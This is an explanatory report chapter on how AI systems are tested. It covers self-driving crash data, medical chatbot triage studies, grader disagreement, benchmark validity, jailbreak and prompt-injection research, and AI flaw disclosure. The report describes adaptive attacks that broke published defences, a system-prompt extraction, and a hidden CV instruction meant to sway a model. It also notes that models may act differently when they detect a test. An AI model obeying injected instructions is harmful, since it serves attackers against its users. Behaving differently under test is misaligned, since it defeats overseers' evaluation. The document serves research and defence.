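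The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles, and the cities in it have little snow. It excludes crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo, because police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that weren't touched. One such excluded crash happened in October 2025, when a Waymo entered a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge by mistake and stopped in a lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

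The system also changed over the 271 million miles. Waymo pools the results of many software and hardware versions because dividing them would leave too few crashes for a useful comparison. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warns that these constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions about the current version. Waymo evaluates each version before release to decide whether it is safe enough, and uses the crash record only afterwards, to check whether that process works.

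Freeways have been a difficult test of the process. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025. After several incidents in construction zones in May 2026, it paused them nationwide, made changes and gradually resumed them from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco. There was no collision and nobody was hurt, but six days later California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard".

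## Where does human judgment enter the testing of AI?

Crashes are fairly easy to count, but bad medical advice is harder because someone has to decide which advice is bad. Tests of medical chatbots depend on such decisions at every stage, and a widely discussed test from early 2026 shows where people make them.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it within days. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in one version with symptoms only and another that added findings such as laboratory results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient mentioned misleading advice from a friend or relative. This made 960 questions. The chatbot had to answer each with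 a letter:

- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
- B: make an appointment for some time in the coming weeks
- C: get medical attention in the next day or two
- D: go to an emergency department immediately

Three physicians had already chosen the right letter for each description, or two neighbouring letters if both were reasonable. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health chose C instead of D. OpenAI has probably changed the product since, so the rate may be out of date, but any such test involves the choices behind it.

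### What counts as harm

Ramaswamy and colleagues counted any advice less urgent than the physicians' letter rating as under-triage. A wrong rating does not necessarily mean that a patient was harmed, and other researchers define under-triage differently. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of earlier studies, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%. It suggests that the lowest rate may reflect a stricter definition that counts only harm.

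*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) defines harm in much more detail. Its test uses 100 cases adapted from questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions in these cases on a scale from 1 (taking the action could do severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could do severe harm). An error counts as severe only if all three raters of that action independently considered it severe. AI systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, mostly by leaving something out. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases. Requiring only two of the three raters to agree could have raised these figures but not lowered them, even though the systems' answers would have been the same.

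### Which questions represent real use

The 52% figure comes from only four descriptions of two conditions. Severe asthma attack accounts for 28 of the 33 misses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounts for the other five. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health answered all 128 of those questions correctly. Pooling the two sets would give 33 misses in 192, or 17%.

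The team had good reason to keep the sets apart, because the contrast suggests that the chatbot fails when an emergency depends on how the illness is developing. But neither 52% nor 17% is an estimate of how often users receive dangerous advice, because nobody had weighted the scenarios by how often people ask about them, as an operational profile would.

The form of the questions matters too. Patients rarely write down exact symptom durations in a neat order, and a chatbot can normally ask them for more information, which this test forbade. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the same 60 descriptions to six leading models, changing the wording and the form of the answer separately. Under-triage on the four emergency descriptions varied widely:

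| | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Reworded as a patient might write it | 21% | 50% |

Across all 60 descriptions, the format mattered much less, with accuracy between 79% and 84%. Accuracy on the emergencies was lowest with free text because the models usually gave conditional advice. They told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to check glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. Graders who had to turn this advice into a letter often chose C, but the models chose D every time for that patient when they had to pick a letter themselves.

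Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the original rate depends on the format. They acknowledge that each format produced new answers, so the advice itself may also have changed. They also had no access to ChatGPT Health, so they could not test how it would have done in free text. One way to avoid this kind of gap is to test a medical device as deployed, "and not the foundation model standing alone", as the FDA proposes in a discussion paper cited by *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026).

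### How hard to push the model

Testers must judge how hard to push an AI system, because straightforward questions alone will miss failures and pushing very hard may produce failures that few users would encounter. Ramaswamy and colleagues pushed moderately, adding a misleading remark such as a friend's opinion that the problem was nothing serious. In borderline cases, this raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%.

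In the team's most disturbing result, ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis-line banner in all 16 variants when a patient described suicidal thoughts, but in none when the same patient also reported normal laboratory results. The laboratory results should not have mattered, and an ordinary set of test questions would probably not have included that comparison. But the team asked each question only once, so we can learn little from the study about how often the chatbot answers an identical question differently.

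Models also often identify their situation as a likely test and may then behave differently, so test results are weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

### Who grades the answers

A computer could read the letters in the ChatGPT Health test, so the judgment lay in the physicians' answer key. Researchers usually report agreement between graders as kappa, which allows for lucky matches:

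κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On this measure, perfect agreement scores 1 and agreement no better than chance scores 0. The measure has several versions, so comparisons between studies are rough. The three physicians reached 0.90. All three co-wrote the study and used guidelines that one of them had collected, which probably helped. Agreement about real patients can be much lower. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses and physicians who rated the urgency of the same cases reached only 0.42.

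Free-text answers require more judgment. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of replies to health questions, uses criteria written by physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians about whether a reply met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people who did so at random would agree 65% of the time. These figures give a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of a little under 0.4.

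Physicians split in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out important facts, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. The rate was almost the same, 13.4%, where medicine has no settled answer, so genuine medical uncertainty did not explain the disagreement. Test writers could supply the missing facts, but this would reduce disagreement only a little, because ambiguity and missing facts explained about 3% of the variation. It would also make the questions less realistic, since patients leave things out. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark that compared two groups of physicians, found that they often split on plausible answers that did not spell out details such as when to seek emergency care.

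Physicians cannot read every answer in a large test, so developers often use a language model to grade them. Good evidence supports this. Wu and colleagues found that their automatic grader agreed with physicians at a kappa of 0.80, while the physicians agreed with one another at 0.78. The HealthBench grader also matches physicians about as well as they match one another.

AI graders that agree with people on average can still have systematic biases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists known preferences for longer answers, for answers in a certain position and for the grader's own output. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one of the stronger graders changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order. *MeditronFO* (2026) replaced HealthBench's usual grader with another model. One chatbot's score then fell by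 6.4 points on one part of the test and rose on others, so adding a constant could not correct for the change.

Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. If three graders each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same errors, it is still wrong 10% of the time. Language models are close to the second case. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites a study of more than 350 models in which the more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

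Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two model graders, which disagreed on 11.5% of the reworded free-text answers. They asked a physician to check a small sample of mostly difficult cases, then to look again at the 15 most contested. In all 15, the physician agreed with at least one grader about what the chatbot had recommended, but the physician's own view of the right advice fell within the official answer key in only six. Ramaswamy and colleagues had written that no experienced clinician would delay care in the emergencies ChatGPT Health missed. This physician disagreed that the asthma patient, who accounts for most of the 52%, clearly needed the emergency department.

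### What score is enough

Ramaswamy and colleagues set no pass mark. Even if they had, whether a product passed could depend on how the testers calculated the score. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended exactly the expected level of urgency in 77.3% of responses. Counting other answers that the researchers had listed in advance as acceptable raised the figure to 88.7%.

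Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, show how much the choice of score can matter. The test has 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, and Kelly and colleagues used these answers to calculate how often a model would be right on a single try, at least once in 16 tries (four per question), and on all 16 tries.

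Suppose a model always answers three questions in a group correctly and gets the fourth right in five of six attempts. Its average accuracy on a single try is 96%. But if it must answer each question correctly on four tries, its chance of getting all 16 right is only one in three, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts at the fourth question avoid the mistake.

| Model | At least once in 16 tries | Single try | All 16 tries |
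|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 100% | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 100% | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 100% | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (12th place) | 99.3% | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader by 7 percentage points on the first measure and by 29 on the second.

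The right measure depends on how the model will be used. Someone who can recognise a good answer and try again may need the model to succeed only once. A hospital that runs the same check on every patient needs the model to succeed every time. The single-try score makes the models look much more dependable for that purpose than they are.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had got wrong, so the 86% is not a success rate for everyday questions. They also chose questions for their "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd. People averaged 91% on the main question in each group, but nobody tested whether they could answer all four versions correctly four times. Kelly and colleagues also had to decide how to score refusals. They counted them as failures, reasoning that a model should not refuse harmless questions, and this lowered Claude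 Opus 5.5's score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models. A benchmark labelled "reasoning" or "safety" may measure something narrower. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

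These findings also depend on judgment. When two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.52. The papers were published in 2024 or earlier, so newer benchmarks may be better.

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe BenchRisk, a project that adapts a process from computer security, the risk assessment that NIST, the US standards institute, publishes for information systems. They asked how a benchmark might mislead someone who relies on it, rather than how an attacker might get into a computer. They found 57 ways this could happen and 196 possible remedies. For instance, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like may tune their models to it, so its owners can restrict access. All 26 benchmarks they examined had significant weaknesses in at least one of five areas,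 such as how long the results stay meaningful.

BenchRisk's scores depend on experts' estimates of how severe each problem is and how much each remedy helps. When five of the researchers separately checked one benchmark for the 196 remedies, they all agreed on 117 (kappa = 0.53). The security method BenchRisk is based on also relies on judgment, because assessors estimate how likely a threat is from the evidence they have and their professional experience.

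### Judgment in security and in assurance cases

Defenders of AI testing can fairly reply that all assurance involves judgment. Security specialists must decide which attackers to worry about and how much a failed attack proves. Shaw points out that ordinary software engineering also relies on expert judgment.

Assurance cases, which argue that a system is fit for use, have a similar problem. ExamAI, a German research project, discussed them with people from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies as a basis for certifying machines that use AI. Adler and Klaes, who proposed the idea, report in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) that objective criteria for accepting a case were hard to find. Ideally, different auditors would always reach the same verdict, but the framework the two researchers considered prescribes how to assess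 a case, not when to accept it.

Quantifying the auditors' confidence would not solve this. Adler and Klaes cite research that found "no plausible justification" for relying on any of the proposed techniques for doing so when deciding which critical systems to deploy. They still prefer assurance cases to checklists. A checklist is faster and cheaper, but it relies on the unstated assumption that completing the listed steps makes a system safe, which may not hold for new technology. An assurance case states the argument so that others can challenge it. Doing that well requires people who understand both safety engineering and data science, and very few people do.

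Security testing and AI testing both depend on human judgment, but AI testing often depends on it at one more point. In security, people use judgment to choose the attacks and decide how serious a success would be. It is usually clear whether an attack worked, because the intruder either got in or did not. In the free-text triage test, graders also had to judge whether each answer was a failure, so the failure rate would be wrong if their standard was wrong.

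### What makes judgment disciplined

Judgment is easier to trust when other people can check it. Wu and colleagues wrote down what each point on their scale meant, and the physicians who rated an action could not see one another's ratings. Ramaswamy and colleagues tied their answer key to 85 citations of clinical guidelines. In both studies, a critic can object to a particular rating, which would be impossible if the researchers had published only a total. Judgment is also easier to trust when the graders have no stake in the result and do not know which system gave an answer.

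Researchers should publish disagreements between graders along with the average score. If doctors disagree about an AI's answer, marking it simply as right or wrong hides that its score depends on who graded it. If the disagreements were published, a hospital could treat disputed answers differently from clear mistakes, perhaps by having its own specialists review them.

Replication can expose choices that the original team did not realise were important. Ramaswamy and colleagues published all their questions and the chatbot's answers, which allowed Fraile Navarro and colleagues to rerun the test. The second team first used 17 scenarios of its own, on which models did 6.4 percentage points better with patient-style messages and free-text answers than in the exam format. An early version of its paper concluded that natural conversation restored the models' performance. The team withdrew that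 general claim after the same change made the models 3.1 points worse on the original 60 descriptions.

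## Can AI systems be attacked, reported on and patched as software is?

Companies often hire people to break into their systems and find weaknesses before criminals do. In a penetration test, the client and the testers first agree on what the testers may attack. The testers then map the system, look for a way in, and use any access they gain to reach something more valuable. Their report describes every successful attack in enough detail for the client's engineers to repeat it. Once the engineers have fixed the weaknesses, the testers try the same attacks again. A red team usually has a broader task, such as obtaining a particular file by any permitted means. AI developers use the term "red teaming" for almost any deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave.

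### The life of a software flaw

Suppose a researcher discovers that the search box in a widely used web-shop program lets visitors read other customers' orders. The flaw would normally go through these stages:

1. Reproduction. The researcher works out which input and which version of the program cause the leak, until it happens every time.
2. Reporting. The researcher tells the vendor privately, or tells a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which contacts all the affected vendors. The researcher then keeps the details secret for a limited time, often a few months, so that the vendors can act.
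3. Numbering. The flaw receives an entry in the public CVE catalogue, and usually a severity score.
4. Repair. Engineers find the faulty lines, correct them, check that everything else still works, and send out a patch.
5. Retesting and publication. The researcher confirms that the old attack now fails, and the details become public.

These stages rely on properties that ordinary programs have. According to NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026), testers traditionally expect a known correct output for each input, the same behaviour every time, logic visible in the source code, and clear security boundaries. AI systems do not meet most of these expectations. The article describes a chatbot whose one rule was never to reveal its hidden instructions. Its developers had tested it against known attacks, but two days after launch a user extracted the instructions with a variation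 the tests had not included.

### David Evans's comparison

David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, has compared how much success different fields allow an attacker. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, presents the comparison like this:

| Field | Chance of success that a good defence allows | Chance at which it counts as broken |
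|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^-128 | 2^-127 |
| System security | 2^-32 | 2^-20 |
| Machine learning | 2^-1 | 2^0 |

By the standard of cryptography, a cipher is broken if an attacker's tiny chance of success doubles. In machine learning, people consider a defence respectable if it stops half of all attacks, and call it broken only when every attack succeeds.

The last row was fair to the research of the time, and it is still fair to some of today's. For one of the image networks in the 2026 verification competition, a verifier could prove that the answer was correct and stable for only 35.5% of test images. The table also reflects a difference in what researchers try to prove. In his own version of the table, from the keynote *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (Evans, 2018), Evans notes that cryptographers require proofs, while for machine learning he writes "making progress?"

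But the comparison exaggerates the gap, because the rows measure different things. The figure for a cipher is the chance of guessing a secret key, while the figure for machine learning is typically the share of test images on which an attacker can cause a mistake. That attacker often knows every weight in the network and has no secret key to guess.

The threshold of 2^-127 is also stricter than users need. In 2011, cryptographers published an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher, that takes about 2^126 steps against a 128-bit key. AES counts as broken under the rule in the table, but banks and governments still rely on it because nobody can carry out that many steps.

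It is fairer to compare an AI product with ordinary software, which attackers break all the time. The middle row makes software look far safer than it is, since a server with a known, unpatched flaw may fail on every attempt. Carlini accepts that most defences in security eventually fall, but he complains that breaking them takes so little effort in machine learning. He calls the field "crypto pre-Shannon", meaning that it still lacks the kind of mathematical definition of security that Claude Shannon gave cryptographers in the 1940s.

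### Defences that passed their authors' tests

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must defeat. Researchers often test a new defence only against existing attacks, and many of these defences later fail. Carlini and colleagues re-examined defences for image networks from a leading 2018 conference and broke seven of the nine they considered in scope. By 2024 Carlini had broken more than 30 published defences and about a dozen unpublished ones.

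Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes an error that reviewers at a top security conference should have caught. A paper proposing a defence claimed that its network still read more than 60% of handwritten digits correctly when an attacker could change the brightness of every pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The claim was impossible, because such an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey, and the network can then be right only about one time in ten. Carlini broke the defence by changing one line of the test code. The authors revised the defence twice, and another one-line change broke each new version.

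These cases are weak evidence about the best work, because anyone who looks for bad papers will find them. But in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini says that even the best results on the CIFAR-10 photographs had barely improved in four years, although researchers had written about 9,000 papers on the problem. He expects language models to be even harder to evaluate. He says he could judge a defence for an image network in two days, but he did not think anyone knew how to do that for a language model.

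Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, took on 12 published defences for language models. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences address jailbreaks, in which users try to get past a model's safeguards. Others address prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in data that the model will read. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The team's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. PIGuard, the last of the four examples below, held up somewhat better:

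| Defence | How it is supposed to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks which text the model should trust | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model to resist harmful requests | 100% |
| PIGuard | uses a second model to detect attacks | 71% |

A fixed set of known attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. The team also ran a competition in which more than 500 human attackers defeated every defence they faced. In a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human attackers, taken together, in 100%.

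The attackers had a lot of computing power, and some could see a detector's confidence scores, which outsiders often cannot. Most of the targets were single research defences, while large companies combine several. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the original tests supported the claims of robustness, and did not try to estimate the risk to a typical user. For nearly all 12 defences, the tests did not support the claims. The researchers accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as in cryptography, but they do not think a day of computing on a cluster of graphics processors is enough.

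### The best-defended commercial models

Companies have made their models considerably harder to jailbreak. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart and finds that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later one for certain requests. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, says the time required rose from ten minutes to seven hours. He attributes the increase to engineering investment, since more capable models were not generally much harder to jailbreak.

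In cryptography, a 40-fold increase in the effort an attack takes is a little over five bits of security. A cipher designer could add at least that much by making the key six bits longer. The increase may still matter a great deal in practice, because most people who want to misuse a model are not experts, and a company has a better chance of noticing someone who keeps trying for seven hours.

The AI Security Institute has nevertheless found weaknesses in every system it has tested. In February 2026 it announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. These jailbreaks work across a wide range of harmful requests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team needed about six hours that spring to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

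FAR.AI, a research non-profit, has tried to put a price on this work. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. It then estimates what an attacker with its tools would have to spend to find one:

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
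|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; more than $14,000 |

FAR.AI warned that the results for the last two were "not a certificate of safety". Five days later its chief executive, Adam Gleave, co-wrote an article mentioning a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol that had produced help with cyberattacks (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). The two findings do not conflict, because the $14,000 applied only to attackers using FAR.AI's tools and was not a general price for breaking the model.

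### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

Valid reports of prompt injection on bug bounty platforms, which pay people for finding flaws, grew by 540% in 2025, according to figures NVISO cites from the platform HackerOne. Many engineers compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an old flaw in websites that use a database. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous.

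SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. When a customer types a name into a search box, a badly written website pastes the name into the middle of a command and sends the result to the database. If someone types text that looks like the end of that command and the start of another, the database may carry out both, and that person can then read or change every record.

The repair is a parameterised query. The website sends the command with a blank in it and sends the customer's text separately. The database interprets the command before it fills in the blank, so it treats any text as a name to search for, including inputs nobody has thought of.

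A language model has no equivalent of the blank. It receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and predicts which token comes next. Suppose a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application. The recruiter knows that the CV is only data, but the hidden sentence may affect the model's prediction, as the recruiter's request may.

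Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to ignore instructions inside such marks, or scan for suspicious sentences. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but the model still has to learn from examples to tell instructions from data, and it can make mistakes. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He has not proved this, and someone may yet design a model that keeps instructions and data apart. For current models, he recommends assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting what the model can do.

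Criminals can talk employees into sending money or revealing passwords, and no patch prevents it. Companies train their staff, but they also restrict what any one employee can do alone. Prompt injection resembles this problem more than it resembles SQL injection, except that an attacker can try thousands of variations of an attack on a model with little effort.

Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, because websites had come to depend on databases before their developers dealt with the flaw. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their products, this time with no complete fix available.

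### From report to repair

Each stage of handling a software flaw becomes harder when the flaw is in a model's behaviour. The first difficulty is reproducing the flaw, because a model may give different answers to the same question. If an attack works once in 20 attempts, an engineer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong. After a repair, the engineer would need about 300 failed attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the attack now works less than once in 100. That result would cover only one wording of the attack, and somebody has to judge whether each answer is harmful. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports include statistics on how often the bad output appears.

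Engineers then have no faulty line to look for. The cause may lie in the training data, in weights that the developer took from another model, or in ordinary code. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that it may be impossible to prove which. That makes it hard to say who is responsible for the repair, since different companies may have supplied the model, the data and the finished product.

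The developer can retrain the model, which may introduce new errors elsewhere, or add a filter that blocks the attack. A stricter filter also blocks more harmless requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are fairly optimistic about repairs, writing that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Nasr and colleagues found that models trained on known attacks could still be broken by new ones. These findings are compatible, because a repair may stop people who copy a published jailbreak, who are probably the majority, but do little against an expert who has a day to work on a new one. A correct repair of an SQL injection flaw stops both kinds of attacker.

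When an AI company repairs a model that runs on its own computers, the repair reaches every user immediately. Most software vendors lack this advantage, because many of their customers install patches late or never. Developers of open-weight models lack it too, because anyone can download these models and the developers cannot recall or patch the copies. Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

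A single jailbreak may also work on models from several companies. Software products can share flaws too, usually because they contain the same code, so vendors can check whether they use it. Models can share a weakness without sharing any code, and the only way to find out which are affected is to try the attack on each. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, therefore treats universal jailbreaks as a problem for vendors to coordinate on, not as one company's bug.

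### Should AI have its own disclosure system?

Bieringer and colleagues argue that simply applying existing reporting practices to AI security is "doomed to fail". The CVE catalogue records newly discovered weaknesses in particular products. But nearly all models are open to the same general kinds of attack, so another entry for a model that can be fooled would add little information. A weakness may also matter in one product but not in another. Confusing red and green, for example, is far more serious for a vision system in a car than for one that sorts apples at a supermarket checkout.

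They would change the system in several ways:

- Reports should record which weaknesses attackers actually exploit, so that developers know what to test for.
- Forms should be quick to fill in, because each harmful input could count as a separate incident and there may be very many.
- Companies should collect harmful inputs and release them to one another in batches. The usual period of secrecy gives a vendor time to repair a flaw, which makes less sense if no full repair exists.
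- If a company cannot share its model, it should identify the cause of the failure and demonstrate it on a public one.
- An independent body should oversee reporting and advise the organisations affected.

"Doomed to fail" is too strong. CVE already covers ordinary flaws in AI software, such as one that Bieringer and colleagues mention in the machine-learning library TensorFlow. Several of their proposals extend existing practice. The batches of harmful inputs would help developers defend against attacks already circulating but, given what Nasr and colleagues found, would probably help less against new ones.

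*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and connects existing reporting systems. It surveys 12 of them and finds that their forms have between 7 and 53 fields, only three allow anonymous reports, and four do not coordinate with other organisations. Its own open-source form has six required fields and can send one report to several developers, CERT/CC and public databases. The form accepts any "flaw", including harmful behaviour that involves no attacker. The two positions are close enough that Sean McGregor and Kevin Paeth coauthored both papers.

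A third proposal, from *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), would let organisations subscribe to the reports that concern them. For example, Meta could receive every report about one of its Llama models, and a government agency could receive every report about cybersecurity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearing house that would also grade each jailbreak, notify all affected companies at once and set a limit on secrecy.

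FLARE-AI is the easiest of these to adopt because no one has to give up an existing system. It deals with the duplication and confusion that reporters face now, but it cannot make a company act on a report. A clearing house could do that only with the companies' cooperation or a legal mandate.

### What companies accept now

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and that only 18% mentioned AI in their policies. Acceptance of different problems varied widely:

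| Problem | Share of policies that accept reports |
|---|---|
| Conventional security flaws | 90% |
| Copying a model by questioning it | 90% |
| Inputs altered to cause a mistake | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| False statements (hallucinations) | 17% |

Companies are most willing to accept reports of problems that look like conventional security flaws. Prompt injection fits because it has a clear victim. When an outsider uses it to steal a user's private files, for instance, the victim is the user. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the victim may be someone else. If a company paid for every reworded jailbreak, it might also have to keep paying indefinitely.

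According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, by August 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic among leading developers had a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay for jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic also has an unpaid programme for jailbreaks that make Claude Fable 5 help with cyberattacks. Anyone can join without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and participants may tell other affected companies and publish after agreeing on the timing.

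Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google says this is because fixing them requires long-term work across several disciplines, and it directs users to the feedback buttons in its products. SpaceXAI gives an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both work with people who look for jailbreaks, so they have an interest in those people being treated better. Still, a company's failure to answer such a report is hard to defend, even if it considers jailbreaks impossible to eliminate.

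### The practices that carry over

Patching works less well for models than for software, but much of the practice around it, such as stating a threat model, does not depend on having a complete patch. *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Evans, 2019), a course on security, includes in the threat model what attackers know and how much they can spend. These details can change a result considerably. Nasr and colleagues' automated attack on a defence called MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how the defence worked and 95% when the attacker did, so reporting either figure without saying what the attacker knew would be misleading.

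Independent attackers are at least as useful for AI as for software, because defences have often passed their authors' own tests before outsiders broke them. But AI companies often control what these outsiders may say about their findings. Anthropic's paid programme forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after they are fixed, and OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all findings. The companies also grade the severity of each jailbreak themselves, often by unpublished rules. Secrecy is reasonable while a dangerous jailbreak still works, but after a fix it mostly protects the company's reputation, and it prevents others from checking the fix. Software vendors have begun to impose similar agreements, so AI companies have copied a recent and disputed security practice instead of the older rule that secrecy ends after a few months.

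Legal protection for researchers can carry over to AI almost unchanged because it concerns people rather than technology. Many software vendors offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or report anyone who looks for flaws in good faith and follows the rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't. However, trying to jailbreak a model normally violates its terms of use, and a safe harbour may not apply if the policy excludes jailbreaks. Companies could remove this doubt by extending the safe harbour to jailbreak research, even if they don't want to pay for the results.

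Shared records need more adaptation. A CVE entry can identify a flaw by product and version, and readers can assume that a given version either has the flaw or doesn't. An entry for an AI model would also have to state how people accessed the model (for instance, through a website or inside another company's product), which settings they used, how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. After a repair, the entry should include new results, since "fixed" could mean anything from blocking a phrase to retraining the model.

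## Can AI be certified at graded levels, as security products are?

A public record of flaws helps people who already use a product, but people deciding whether to buy it often want an independent expert to examine it first. The main international system for examining security products this way is the Common Criteria, which governments rely on when buying firewalls, operating systems or passport chips. As of March 2021, 17 countries issued Common Criteria certificates and another 14 accepted them, according to *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022).

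### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes evaluations from the viewpoint of someone who used to perform them at a US laboratory. A typical one has five steps:

1. The vendor writes a security target. This document draws a boundary around part of the product, lists the security functions inside it, and states what the vendor assumes about everything outside.
2. The vendor gives an accredited laboratory the product and supporting evidence, such as design documents and manuals.
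3. Laboratory staff set up the product by following the vendor's manual, run the required tests and look for vulnerabilities. If the product is a router, they may send it deliberately broken digital certificates and watch whether it rejects them.
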